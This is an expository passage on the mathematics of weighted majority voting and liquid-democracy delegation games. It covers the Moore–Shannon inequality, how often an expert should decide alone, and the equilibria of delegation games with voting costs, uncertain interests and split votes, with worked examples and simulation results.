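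This is less obvious than it sounds, because some weights let a minority win. With weights 5, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the two voters with four votes each outvote the other three by eight to seven, even though the three are more likely to be right if all five are equally accurate. The proof can't check each possible division of the voters separately, so it tracks how the group's accuracy, $h(q)$, changes as the voters become more accurate.

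The main step is the Moore–Shannon inequality,

$$q(1-q)\,h'(q) \; > \; h(q)\,\bigl(1-h(q)\bigr),$$

where $h'(q)$ is the rate at which group accuracy rises with individual accuracy. Moore and Shannon published their work in 1956, in a study of how to build reliable circuits from unreliable relays. A voter who may be wrong plays the same role in the mathematics as a relay that may fail.

To derive the inequality, let $X$ be the number of correct votes among $n$ voters. Let $D$ be 1 if the group decides correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average value of $D$ is $h(q)$. A particular pattern of votes with $k$ correct ones has probability $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$. Differentiating this multiplies it by $(k-nq)/(q(1-q))$. Adding up over all patterns in which the group is right gives

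$$q(1-q)\,h'(q) = \operatorname{Cov}(D, X),$$

where the covariance measures how far $D$ and $X$ rise and fall together. Writing $X$ as $D + (X-D)$ splits the covariance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(D,X) = h(q)\bigl(1-h(q)\bigr) + \operatorname{Cov}(D, X-D).$$

The first part is the variance of $D$, so we only need to show that the second is not negative. If one voter switches from wrong to right, $X$ rises by one and $D$ either stays the same or rises by one, so neither $D$ nor $X-D$ falls. Since the votes are independent, it follows that $D$ and $X-D$ cannot have a negative covariance.

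The covariance is strictly positive if the same voter can raise both quantities. Any voter who sometimes decides the outcome can do so. When their vote is decisive, switching it from wrong to right raises $D$. Because this voter isn't a dictator, the switch sometimes leaves the outcome unchanged, and then it raises $X-D$, which proves the inequality. With a dictator, $D$ depends only on the dictator's vote and $X-D$ only on the other votes, so the covariance is zero and the group is exactly as accurate as the dictator.

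Dividing the inequality by $q(1-q)$ and by $h(q)(1-h(q))$ gives

$$\frac{h'(q)}{h(q)(1-h(q))} \; > \; \frac{1}{q(1-q)}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the log-odds of $h$ rise, and the right side is the rate for the log-odds of $q$. At $q = 0.5$, every pattern of votes is equally likely and, without ties, exactly half of the patterns give a correct decision, so both log-odds are zero. Above 0.5, the group's log-odds rise faster than the individual's, so $h(q)$ is greater than $q$.

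The curve of group accuracy against individual accuracy crosses the diagonal from below at one half. *Generalized S-Shapedness of Reliability Functions* credits Moore and Shannon with showing that such curves cross it in an S shape.

The advantage over a single member can be small. Suppose five voters each have accuracy 0.7. With one vote each, the group is right with probability 0.837. If one of them has three votes and the others have one each, the probability falls to 0.766, because the other four can outvote that member only if they all agree. With nine such voters, one with seven votes and the others with one each, it is 0.717.

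The result can fail if ties are possible, because two equally accurate voters who settle ties with a fair coin are no more accurate than one. It can also fail if voters differ in accuracy, because the group of five has no dictator under direct voting and is still less accurate than its best member.

### How often the expert should decide alone

Several studies identify which rule is best for which groups. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when it is best to follow the expert, use simple majority or use a rule in between. It also covers decision makers who favour one option from the start. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for four classes of rule, which together include every rule that can be optimal in a group of fewer than six.

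These conditions don't show how common each case is, which depends on how accuracy varies among the people who form groups. *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (1998) studies groups whose members' skills follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones rare. If the log-odds follow this distribution independently, the probability that one member outweighs all the others is easy to calculate. A given member's log-odds exceed those of a first colleague with probability one half. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the excess has the same distribution as before and again exceeds the next colleague's log-odds with probability one half. Since any of the $n$ members could be the one who outweighs the rest, the probability is

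$$\frac{n}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

Letting the most accurate member decide alone is the best rule in 75% of cases for groups of three, about 31% for groups of five and about 3.5% for groups of nine. Simple majority rule is best in the remaining 25% of cases for groups of three, but in only about 1% for groups of five. About two thirds of groups of five, including Grofman's, need a rule between these two.

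A simple majority can beat the most accurate member without being the best rule. Grofman and colleagues report results for members' accuracies that follow a normal distribution whose variance shrinks as the group grows. If the mean accuracy is below 0.55, the majority is more likely to be right than the most accurate member in groups of up to 35. If the mean is between 0.59 and 0.77, this holds only for groups of up to 11. They caution that these results need some qualification.

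Choosing between these rules requires knowing how accurate the members are. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate this without knowing any of the right answers, by counting how often each member agrees with the majority over many questions. If the majority is right with probability $P$, independently of a member with accuracy $q$, the two agree with probability $r$, where

$$r - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2P-1)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

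A member's agreement rate minus one half is then proportional to their accuracy minus one half. For accuracies between 0.55 and 0.76, this difference is also roughly proportional to the log-odds, so the group can use it as a weight. The approximation is poor for a member with accuracy 0.99, who would get too few votes.

Shapley and Grofman mention an unpublished application by Nicholas Miller, who combined people's answers on multiple-choice exams into the answers of one hypothetical candidate. This candidate scored well above the average, which is easier than outscoring the best real candidate.

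## How agents who seek their own accuracy delegate

In a delegation game, the weights result from choices that agents make for their own reasons, whereas a planner who knew everyone's accuracy could set them by log-odds. In the game of Bloembergen and colleagues, each agent wants their vote to go to the answer that is best for them, with as little effort as possible.

### What a vote and a delegation are worth

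As in the two-agent game, an agent $i$ who votes receives their accuracy minus the effort of voting, $q_i - e_i$. The model assumes that this is at least 0.5, because an agent who would get less could toss a coin instead. When interests can differ, an agent who delegates receives

$$q_g\,p_{ig} + (1-q_g)(1-p_{ig}),$$

where $g$ is their guru and $p_{ig}$ is the probability that the same answer is best for both. The first term covers the case in which the guru shares the agent's interest and votes correctly. The second covers a guru with the opposite interest who votes wrongly and so helps the agent by accident. A guru with accuracy 0.9 who shares the agent's interest with probability 0.8 is worth 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If they certainly share an interest, the guru is worth exactly their accuracy. A cycle is still worth 0.5.

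### Two cases with a guaranteed equilibrium

A pure equilibrium is one in which nobody randomises. Bloembergen and colleagues prove that one always exists in two cases.

In the first, interests are fixed, so any two agents either certainly agree about which answer is best or certainly disagree. A guru with the opposite interest is worth at most 0.5, so nobody gains by choosing one, and the proof can treat each camp separately. It builds an equilibrium piece by piece. It divides the camp's network into components, which are sets of agents who can all reach one another by following links. Links between two components run in only one direction, since otherwise they would form a single component. At least one component therefore has no links leading out.

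The construction starts with such a component. The member with the highest accuracy minus effort votes, and the others delegate to this guru, directly or through a chain. The guru could stop voting only by creating a cycle, which would give it a payoff of 0.5. The others get the guru's accuracy with no effort deducted, which is at least what any of them would net by voting.

The procedure then moves to components whose outgoing links lead only to finished components. If the best guru available outside the component is worth more than any member's net payoff from voting, the whole component delegates to that guru. Otherwise, the member with the highest net payoff from voting casts a vote, and the rest delegate to that member. Repeating this step eventually covers everyone.

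At equilibrium, the group can be less accurate than its most accurate member. Suppose A and B can delegate to each other and to C, but C cannot delegate and so must vote. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.7, and voting takes efforts of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, respectively. After subtracting effort, A would get 0.65 by voting and B would get 0.60. Both delegate to C because that gives them 0.7 without the effort of voting, so the group is right with probability 0.7.

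In the second case, voting is free, but agents are unsure whether they share an interest. Everyone starts by voting, and the agents then take turns switching to their best response, the choice that gives them the highest utility given what the others are doing. If no switch harms anyone else, each one raises the sum of utilities. There are finitely many combinations of choices, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

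It remains to show that a switch harms nobody. It affects only the agents whose chains run through the one who switches, and they all get the same new guru. With one right answer for everybody, a guru who is better for one is better for all. With uncertain interests, Bloembergen and colleagues need a good deal of algebra, but there is a shorter route. Let $x_i$ be the probability that "yes" is the best answer for agent $i$, independently of what is best for anyone else. The value of guru $g$ to agent $i$ is then

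$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(2x_i-1)\,(2x_g-1)(2q_g-1).$$

The last two factors depend only on the guru. All agents who lean towards "yes" therefore rank gurus in the same order, and all who lean towards "no" rank them in the reverse order. An agent delegates only if doing so is worth more than 0.5, which requires a guru who leans the same way. So everyone with the same guru leans the same way, and they agree on whether a new guru would be an improvement. If the guru is the agent who switches, the followers also benefit. Gurus value their own vote more than their followers do, because they are certain to share their own interest, so any replacement that is an improvement for the guru is also one for the followers.

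This argument fails if interests are correlated, because one agent's switch can then harm another. In the earlier three-agent example, agent 2's delegation to agent 3 leaves agent 1 worse off than a coin toss would, so agent 1 goes back to voting. The agents still reach an equilibrium. Effort causes the same problem, because a guru with accuracy 0.9 may delegate to one with accuracy 0.7 to avoid the effort of voting, and each follower then loses 0.2 in accuracy.

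### Games without a pure equilibrium

Bloembergen and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium always exists when voting takes effort and interests are uncertain. If voters can rank gurus in any order, an equilibrium may not exist. Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2019), in *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network*, give an example with three voters who can all delegate to one another. Voter 1 would rather have voter 2 as guru than vote, but would rather vote than have voter 3. Voter 2 feels the same way about voters 3 and 1, and voter 3 about voters 1 and 2. If two or more of them vote, one would rather delegate to another. If only one votes, one of the other two would rather vote than have that guru. *Pirates in Wonderland* (2021) gives a numerical version in which each voter gets ½ from voting, 1 from the guru they like and 0 from the other.

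Escoffier and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. The only connected networks that guarantee an equilibrium for all possible preferences are trees, in which exactly one path joins any two voters. Even when an equilibrium exists, voters who take turns choosing their best response may never reach it.

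Correlated interests can produce the same failure in the accuracy game. This example is calculated from the 2019 definitions. Five agents stand in a ring, and each can delegate only to the next agent clockwise. Each has accuracy 0.9 and effort 0.35, so an agent who votes gets 0.55. Two adjacent agents, picked at random, have one interest and the other three have the opposite one, but nobody knows who was picked. An agent then shares an interest with each neighbour with probability 0.6 and with each of the other two agents with probability 0.2. An agent who delegates therefore gets 0.58 if its guru is a neighbour, but only 0.26 otherwise.

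If the next agent votes, an agent's best choice is to delegate to them, since 0.58 beats 0.55. If the next agent delegates, the agent votes, because the next agent's guru is almost always not the agent's neighbour. The exception is when the chain leads all the way round to the agent, who is then already voting. Voters and delegators would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with five agents.

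Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2018), in *Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences*, found several natural kinds of preferences that guarantee an equilibrium. It also helps if agents all rank gurus by accuracy in the same order, although Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, show that there may still be no equilibrium if agents want power as well as accuracy.

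If agents may randomise, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any of these games, though it may be an unappealing one. The two-agent game with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 and an effort of 0.15 has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which the more accurate agent votes with probability 1/6 and the less accurate one with probability 3/4. At these probabilities each agent is indifferent between voting and delegating, and about 21% of the time they delegate to each other and nobody votes.

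### Why the most accurate agents get every vote

In Zhang and Grossi's greedy delegation game, there are no voting costs and all agents have the same interests, so an agent's utility is the accuracy of their guru, or 0 if they have no guru. The network is connected, meaning that a path of acquaintances joins any two agents, and either of two acquaintances can delegate to the other.

At equilibrium, this game has no cycles of two or more agents, and every vote ends up with an agent of the highest accuracy, $q^*$. If nobody splits their vote, an agent who is in a cycle, or whose chain leads into one, gets 0 but would get at least 0.5 by voting. So there are no cycles, and everyone has a guru.

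Suppose that, at equilibrium, some agent's guru has an accuracy below $q^*$. The most accurate agents must get $q^*$, because they can get it by voting and no guru is more accurate. Any path from the first agent to one of the most accurate agents must therefore include two neighbours, Y and Z, such that Y gets less than $q^*$ and Z gets exactly $q^*$. Z's chain cannot pass through Y, since the two would then have the same guru. Y can therefore get $q^*$ by delegating to Z, so the profile was not an equilibrium.

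The result still holds if agents can split their votes. Zhang and Grossi treat a split vote as a random choice of delegate, so an agent's utility becomes an average, which equals $q^*$ only if the vote is never lost and never reaches a less accurate guru. Suppose Z gets $q^*$ and Y gets less. Z's vote can never pass through Y, because it could then get caught in a cycle on the way, or be lost or reach a less accurate guru after Y, and Z's average would be below $q^*$. So Y can again safely delegate to Z and get $q^*$, which means that everyone gets $q^*$ at equilibrium. This also rules out cycles, because agents in a cycle lose their votes, and any chance of that would put their averages below $q^*$.

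When agents can split their votes, whether an equilibrium can contain a cycle depends on what a share means. Suppose two agents have accuracy 0.9. The first keeps half of their vote and delegates half to the second, who delegates everything back. If the shares are probabilities, then half of the time the agents delegate to each other and neither votes, so each gets 0.45 and would do better to vote. Zhang and Grossi also consider shares that are actual transfers of voting power. The votes then move back and forth until the first agent holds two thirds of the weight and the second holds one third. No vote is lost and both agents get 0.9, so this cycle is an equilibrium.

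The proof depends on free voting, because otherwise the most accurate agents might prefer a slightly worse guru to the effort of voting.

### The groups of five and nine

In the group with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the two strong agents hold all five votes at equilibrium. If votes cannot be split, one of them has at least three and decides alone, so the group is right with probability 0.9. An equal split between the two, with ties broken by a fair coin, gives the same probability. This is higher than the 0.877 from direct voting and equal to the best member's accuracy, but lower than the 0.927 that the best weights would give.

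In the group of nine, the agent with accuracy 0.75 ends up with all nine votes. The group's accuracy is then 0.75, compared with 0.908 under direct voting. None of the other eight agents would take their vote back, because that would lower their own utility from 0.75 to 0.7.

This outcome doesn't require everyone to know the best agent. Suppose the nine agents stand in a row, with the best at one end, and each knows only the agents next to them. At first, only the best agent's neighbour has a reason to delegate, because everyone else knows only people with accuracy 0.7. Once the neighbour has delegated, a vote passed to the neighbour reaches the best agent, whose accuracy is 0.75, so the next agent in the row delegates too. The best agent collects the votes one by one, through a chain of up to eight delegations.

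A single best agent therefore becomes a dictator in every greedy delegation game on a connected network, however small their lead. An agent with accuracy 0.701 among eight with accuracy 0.7 would get all the votes. Several gurus can share the weight only if they tie for the highest accuracy, as in the group of seven.

### 250 agents who take turns

Bloembergen and colleagues simulated best responses in networks of 250 agents with one right answer for everybody. Accuracies averaged 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The networks were of four types:

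- random networks, in which each pair of agents has the same chance of being linked
- regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours
- small-world networks, which combine tight clusters with short paths between them
- scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many neighbours

The team ran 2,500 simulations for each setting. All agents began by voting, then took turns choosing the best option among their neighbours and themselves. They could see how accurate their neighbours' votes currently were, including the effect of delegations already made.

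When voting took no effort, every run ended with the most accurate agent as the only guru. In a second set of runs, voting took a small effort, averaging 0.025. The table shows results for three network densities, averaged over the four types of network.

| Average number of neighbours | Switches needed, free voting | Switches needed, costly voting | Accuracy of the best agent | Average accuracy at the end, costly voting |
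|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 298.1 | 294.7 | 0.8908 | 0.8906 |
| 12 | 254.2 | 252.9 | 0.8904 | 0.8897 |
| 24 | 250.0 | 249.9 | 0.8910 | 0.8893 |

Leaving a single guru takes at least 249 switches, since everyone else has to stop voting. In the densest networks, almost everybody switched exactly once. In sparse networks, some agents first chose a good neighbour and later switched again to reach someone better. With four neighbours each, agents needed about 318 switches in total in small-world networks, where the average distance between two agents was 5.0 steps, and about 278 in scale-free networks, where it was 3.4. Bloembergen and colleagues suspect that longer distances slow the process but had not tested this statistically.

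The runs with costs also all converged, although no theorem guarantees that best responses converge in that case. Each ended with a single guru, whose accuracy was within 1% of the best agent's. A guru with accuracy 0.89 thus decided for 250 people whose direct majority would have been right almost every time. The simulations strongly support the claim that votes concentrate, at least when costs are low. With an average cost of 0.025, an agent has little reason to accept a much worse guru.

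### When voting costs too much

When voting takes more effort, the only guru can be barely more accurate than a coin flip. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a group in which one agent has an accuracy just above 0.5, votes without effort and cannot delegate. The others can delegate to anyone and are always right if they vote, but voting takes them an effort of almost 0.5.

For example, suppose a group has one agent with accuracy 0.52 and 99 experts with accuracy 1, and voting lowers an expert's utility by 0.49. An expert then gets 0.51 by voting and 0.52 by delegating to the first agent, so no expert votes at equilibrium. The first agent ends up with all 100 votes, and the group is right only 52% of the time.

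If one expert voted, the other 98 could delegate to them and gain 0.48 each. Together they would gain about 47, while the expert would lose 0.01. But the expert's utility doesn't include the others' gains, so the expert has no reason to accept even this small loss. A small payment to one expert would solve the problem, but the game has no payments.

In the two-agent game with voting costs, the agents might have reached a better equilibrium instead of the bad one. Here every equilibrium has the same guru, so coordinating on a different equilibrium would not help.

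### Voters who may not turn up

Cycles are harmful in all these games because an agent who delegates does not vote, so no one in a cycle votes. Brill and colleagues model standing delegations, where each voter turns up with a fixed probability and an absent voter's vote passes along the chain to the first person who is present. In that model, a cycle can save votes that would otherwise be lost.

Two voters stand 0.1 apart on the political line and tolerate a distance of 0.25, as in the earlier example, and each turns up half of the time. Each values casting their own vote at 0.25 and having the other cast it for them at 0.15. Without a delegate, a voter's expected value is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Naming the other as delegate adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15, for a total of about 0.163. They therefore name each other, and this cycle reduces the chance that a voter's vote is lost from 50% to 25%.

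Brill and colleagues prove that every group of two or more voters linked by delegations contains exactly one cycle at equilibrium, under two assumptions. The first is that acceptance is mutual, so if one voter accepts another as a representative, the second also accepts the first. The second is that no voter is certain to vote or to stay away. To see why a cycle forms, suppose a chain ended with a voter who had named no delegate. Whoever delegated to this last voter must find them acceptable. Because acceptance is mutual, the last voter would gain by naming that person as a substitute, which would create a cycle.

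The result fails without mutual acceptance. If A accepts B but B doesn't accept A, then A delegates to B, B delegates to nobody, and there is no cycle. Some instances also have no pure equilibrium, including some with only three voters and some with four voters and mutual acceptance. Such cases seem to be rare, because best responses led to an equilibrium in all 20,000 instances that the team tested.

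These voters care about political distance, but uncertain attendance would also create cycles among agents who care about accuracy. Suppose the best agent in the group of nine, with accuracy 0.75, and a colleague with accuracy 0.7 each turn up with probability 0.8, and a lost vote is worth 0. Without a substitute, the best agent's vote has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Naming the colleague as a substitute adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7, which raises this to about 0.71. The colleague also gains by naming the best agent, so the two form a cycle.

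Standing delegations would also usually keep votes from concentrating, because anyone who turns up casts their own vote. If each of the nine agents turned up with probability 0.8, about seven would vote in person on average, and the best agent could collect only the absent agents' votes.

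## When equilibrium accuracy exceeds that of the best agent

In the greedy delegation game, every vote ends up with the agents who share the highest accuracy, $q^*$. Whether the group's accuracy exceeds $q^*$ depends on how many such agents there are and how they divide the votes. Throughout, $q^*$ is strictly between 0.5 and 1, and a fair coin settles ties.

### How many agents share the top accuracy

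If one agent is more accurate than everyone else, that agent holds all the votes and the group's accuracy is exactly $q^*$. This happens in the group of nine, where the agent with accuracy 0.75 decides everything.

Two tied agents, as in the group of five, do no better. If one has more votes, that agent decides alone, and if they have equally many, the coin toss that breaks the tie leaves the pair's accuracy at $q^*$.

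With three or more gurus at $q^*$, the group's accuracy exceeds $q^*$ as long as none of them holds more than half of the votes. If no ties are possible, this follows from the result for equally accurate voters. If ties are possible, a suitable tiny change to the weights breaks every tie, and the opposite change breaks every tie the other way. When a fair coin decides ties, the group's accuracy is the average of its accuracies under these two sets of weights. A guru with less than half of the votes is not a dictator under either set, and a guru with exactly half is a dictator under only one. At least one of the two accuracies is therefore above $q^*$ and neither is below it, so their average is above $q^*$.

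For example, suppose three gurus, each with accuracy 0.9, have weights 2, 1 and 1. A tie occurs when the first guru disagrees with the other two. If ties go to the first guru, that guru is a dictator and the group's accuracy is 0.9. If ties go to the other two, the group decides by ordinary majority and its accuracy is 0.972. If a fair coin breaks ties, the group's accuracy is 0.936.

### Equal weights give the most accurate equilibrium

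Zhang and Grossi prove that if $m$ of the $n$ agents tie for the highest accuracy, no equilibrium is more accurate than one in which each of those $m$ agents has $n/m$ votes.

The proof first identifies the equilibria. If all $n$ votes reach tied agents, everyone gets $q^*$, which is the most anyone can get, so the profile is an equilibrium. Conversely, in every equilibrium, all the votes reach tied agents. To find the most accurate equilibrium, we therefore only need the best weights for these $m$ agents.

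The log-odds rule gives equally accurate agents equal weights, so the group is most accurate when it always follows the majority of them. If they split evenly, both answers are equally likely to be right, so tossing a coin does not reduce accuracy.

The group also would not do better with only some of the tied agents as gurus. Zhang and Grossi use the Condorcet jury theorem to show this, but it already follows from the previous step, because leaving an agent out amounts to giving that agent a weight of zero, and no set of weights does better than equal ones.

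When everyone can delegate to everyone, split votes make it easy to give the tied agents equal weight. They vote directly, and every other agent splits its vote evenly among them. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Number of tied agents | $q^*$ = 0.6 | $q^*$ = 0.7 | $q^*$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.991 |
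| 7 or 8 | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.997 |

Four agents tied for most accurate are no more accurate as a group than three, so an equilibrium in which the fourth has no votes can be just as accurate. The number of less accurate agents does not affect group accuracy, because none of them votes at equilibrium.

In Zhang and Grossi's 2021 version, ties count as correct, and the theorem is false under that rule. Suppose three agents each have accuracy 0.9, and one divides its vote evenly between the other two, who then have 1.5 votes each. This is an equilibrium with accuracy 0.99, compared with 0.972 for equal weights. The 2022 version breaks ties at random, which removes this problem.

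### Seven agents, five of them tied

Zhang and Grossi illustrate the theorem with the group of seven, in which five agents have accuracy 0.9. They specify only those five. The other two never vote at equilibrium, so their accuracy of 0.6 does not affect the figures below. If agents must delegate whole votes, the seven votes can be divided among up to five gurus in 13 ways. In seven of these, one guru has at least four votes and decides alone.

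| Weights of the gurus | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| One guru has four or more | 0.90000 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.96552 |
| 3, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 2 or 3, 2, 1, 1 or 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.97200 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.98496 |
| 1.4 each (split votes) | 0.99144 |

The best equilibrium with whole votes has two gurus with two votes each and three with one vote each. The group is right if both two-vote gurus are right (probability 0.81). If only one of them is right (0.18), the group is right when at least two of the other three gurus are (0.972). The group's accuracy is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.972 = 0.98496.

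The group's accuracy is below 0.99144 because the two heavier gurus can outvote the other three by four votes to three. The probability that the two are right and the three are wrong is 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00081, while the probability of the reverse is 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.00729. Following the two instead of the three therefore lowers the group's accuracy by the difference, 0.00648.

A group with more gurus can be less accurate. When all five strong agents vote, with weights 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the group is less accurate than with three gurus whose weights are 3, 2 and 2. The guru with weight 3 loses only if all four others disagree, so the group often follows that guru against a majority of the five.

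Split votes have an advantage in this example because the group has seven members. With ten agents, five of them tied, each strong agent could receive one extra whole vote, and the group would reach 0.99144 without any splitting. The gurus don't need equal numbers of votes, as long as any three of them outvote the other two. With five tied agents, the most even division of whole votes achieves this for every group size except 6, 7, 8 and 12. In groups of 6, 8 and 12, some divisions of the gurus end in a tie, and seven is the only size at which two gurus can outvote three. Split votes can therefore matter in a small committee, but in a large group whole votes can achieve the same accuracy if the agents spread them evenly.

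### Votes cast in shares and votes drawn by lot

The figure of 0.99144 assumes that each strong agent actually casts 1.4 votes. According to Zhang and Grossi, the French Pirate Party's platform, Congressus, makes this possible by letting members divide a vote among several delegates. If the two weaker agents each give a fifth of a vote to every strong agent, each strong agent has a weight of 1.4 and the figure is correct.

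In Zhang and Grossi's main model, however, a share of one fifth is a one-in-five chance of delegating the whole vote, so 1.4 is only an average and the strong agents hold whole votes in any actual election. If each of the two weaker agents picks one of the five at random, they pick different agents with probability 4/5 and the same agent with probability 1/5. The expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac45 \times 0.98496 + \tfrac15 \times 0.96552 \approx 0.981.$$

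This is below the 0.985 of the best equilibrium with whole votes, and even slightly below the 0.983 that the seven agents would reach by voting directly.

Average weights don't determine the accuracy of a lottery. Suppose one of the weaker agents delegates to the five strong agents with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the other with probabilities 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The average weights are again exactly 1.4, but the two weaker agents now pick the same delegate only 4% of the time, and expected accuracy rises to about 0.984.

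When votes are delegated by lottery, no equilibrium is more accurate than the best equilibrium with whole votes. At equilibrium, an agent's average utility is $q^*$ only if every profile the lottery might draw sends that agent's vote to a tied agent. Each of these profiles is therefore an equilibrium with whole votes, and the lottery's accuracy is an average of their accuracies. Zhang and Grossi claim that weighted delegations sometimes allow better equilibria than whole delegations. This is true when votes are cast in shares, but when they are drawn by lot, the apparent improvement comes only from averaging the weights before counting the votes.

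Averaging the weights first is harmless for other purposes. In *Power in Liquid Democracy: A Network Centrality Approach*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) study voters who have each named a delegate but sometimes vote in person. They prove that a voter's expected weight is the same whether one draws a whole delegation profile at random or follows the flow of voting rights from person to person. For example, a voter with two direct followers, each of whom delegates with probability $p$, has an expected weight of $1+2p$ either way. The two methods agree because a voter's weight is a sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. But averaging the weights first can give the wrong group accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a shift in weight changes which gurus can outvote the others.

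The agents' utilities in the greedy game are also simple averages. An agent who delegates by lottery to one of five gurus with accuracy 0.9 gets a utility of 0.9, as does an agent who gives each of them a fifth of a vote. The choice between shares and lotteries therefore changes the group's accuracy, but no agent in the seven-agent example has a reason to prefer either.

### What a lead of 0.001 does

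The group's equilibrium accuracy can exceed that of its best agent, $q^*$, only when agents tie exactly for the highest accuracy. Take three agents with accuracies 0.900, 0.899 and 0.899. If all three voted, their majority would be right with probability 0.972. At equilibrium, the first agent holds all three votes, so the group is right with probability 0.900.

Suppose instead that all three agents have accuracy 0.899. Direct voting is then an equilibrium, with group accuracy 0.971. If one agent improves to 0.900, the other two each gain 0.001 by delegating to that agent. The group's accuracy then falls to 0.900, so it makes more than three times as many mistakes as before.

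If accuracies are drawn from a continuous distribution, as in the simulations of Bloembergen and colleagues, an exact tie has probability zero, so the tied-agents theorem would almost never apply. The absence of ties explains why every run ended with a single guru when voting took no effort and the agents took turns revising their choices.

But the agents would also need very precise information to act on so small a lead. Estimating the difference between accuracies of 0.900 and 0.899 with a standard error of 0.001 would require observing both agents on about 180,000 questions. A real group would more likely know that each of the three agents was right on 18 of the last 20 questions. Agents who delegate based on such records would treat the three as tied, and direct voting would be an equilibrium given their beliefs. Coarse information can therefore make a group more accurate than exact information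 would.

The definition of equilibrium can also be relaxed to ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing their own choice. Direct voting among the three agents meets this condition with ε = 0.001. *Pirates in Wonderland* proves that, even when voters may value delegates in any way, for any ε between 0 and 1 some ε-equilibrium achieves at least a fraction ε of the best possible sum of utilities. With ε = 0.001, this guarantees only 0.1% of that sum, and it concerns summed utility rather than group accuracy. The near-tied group does much better than the guarantee because its members agree about who is more accurate and differ very little in accuracy.

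Agents would also be more likely to vote directly if delegating took a little effort, such as finding and registering a delegate. An agent with accuracy 0.899 would not accept an effort of 0.002 to gain 0.001 in accuracy. In the group of nine, an effort of more than 0.05 would keep all the agents voting and preserve the group's accuracy of 0.908. The models of Zhang and Grossi and of Bloembergen and colleagues include no effort for delegating.

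### Any cost of voting removes the second guru

A cost of voting has the opposite effect. Let all agents have the same interest and be able to delegate to one another, and suppose that two of them, $i$ and $j$, both vote at equilibrium. Agent $i$ must not gain by delegating to $j$, and agent $j$ must not gain by delegating to $i$:

$$q_i - e_i \ge q_j, \qquad q_j - e_j \ge q_i.$$

Adding the two conditions and cancelling the accuracies leaves $e_i + e_j \le 0$, which is impossible if voting takes either agent any effort. So if voting takes every agent some effort, there is at most one guru. There is exactly one if some agent gets more than 0.5 from voting, because without a guru everyone would be in a cycle or delegating into one, and that agent would do better to vote.

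The group's accuracy is then that of one agent, so it cannot exceed $q^*$. With a voting cost of 0.001, each strong agent in the group of seven would rather delegate to another strong agent than vote, so the group is right with probability 0.9 and can no longer reach 0.985, let alone 0.991. An agent only has to notice that someone equally good is already voting, whereas near-ties depend on fine differences in accuracy that agents would struggle to notice.

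The argument assumes that nobody randomises. Three agents with accuracy 0.9 and a voting cost of 0.01 also have a mixed equilibrium, calculated here from the definitions of Bloembergen and colleagues. Each agent votes with probability 0.952 and otherwise delegates to one of the other two at random. An agent who delegates saves 0.01 but has a 2.5% chance of ending up in a delegation cycle, which would lower their accuracy by 0.4. The expected loss is 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.01, so each agent is indifferent between voting and delegating. All three vote about 86% of the time, and the group's expected accuracy is about 0.962.

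This equilibrium keeps most of the gain, but it is unstable. If one agent becomes a little more likely to vote, delegating to that agent becomes safer, and the other two prefer to delegate. Agents who take turns choosing their best response end up with a single guru.

The argument also requires that the gurus can reach one another in the network. Suppose that three experts with accuracy 0.9 each know only their own assistant, who has accuracy 0.6, and that the three assistants know one another. Voting reduces an agent's utility by 0.05. Each assistant delegates to their own expert. An expert who stopped voting could delegate only to their assistant, which would create a cycle and give the expert a utility of 0.5 instead of the 0.85 from voting. All three experts therefore keep voting with two votes each, and the group is right with probability 0.972.

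On an incomplete network with a voting cost, several gurus can remain at equilibrium only if their accuracies are exactly equal. If one expert's accuracy rises to 0.901, the other two experts' assistants gain by switching their delegations to that expert's assistant. Their own experts can then delegate through them without creating a cycle, and do so to avoid the voting cost, which leaves a single expert deciding the outcome.

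### Communities that cannot delegate to one another

The gain over the best agent is much more robust when the group consists of separate communities. Zhang and Grossi exclude this case by assuming a connected network, an assumption they aim to relax in future work. Bloembergen and colleagues allow a network with several unconnected parts, and in the equilibrium they construct, each part can have its own guru.

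Take three communities of equal size whose most accurate members have accuracies of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.8. Members can delegate within their community but not outside it. If voting is free and each community has a single most accurate member, that member collects all of its votes. The three gurus have equal weights, so any two outvote the third, and the group's accuracy is

$$0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.64 - 0.85 \times 0.04 = 0.912.$$

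The second term is the probability that the best guru is wrong and the other two are both right. The third is the probability that the best guru is right and the other two are both wrong. The condition from the log-odds rule also holds, because the best guru's odds, about 5.7, are less than the product of the other two gurus' odds, which is 16.

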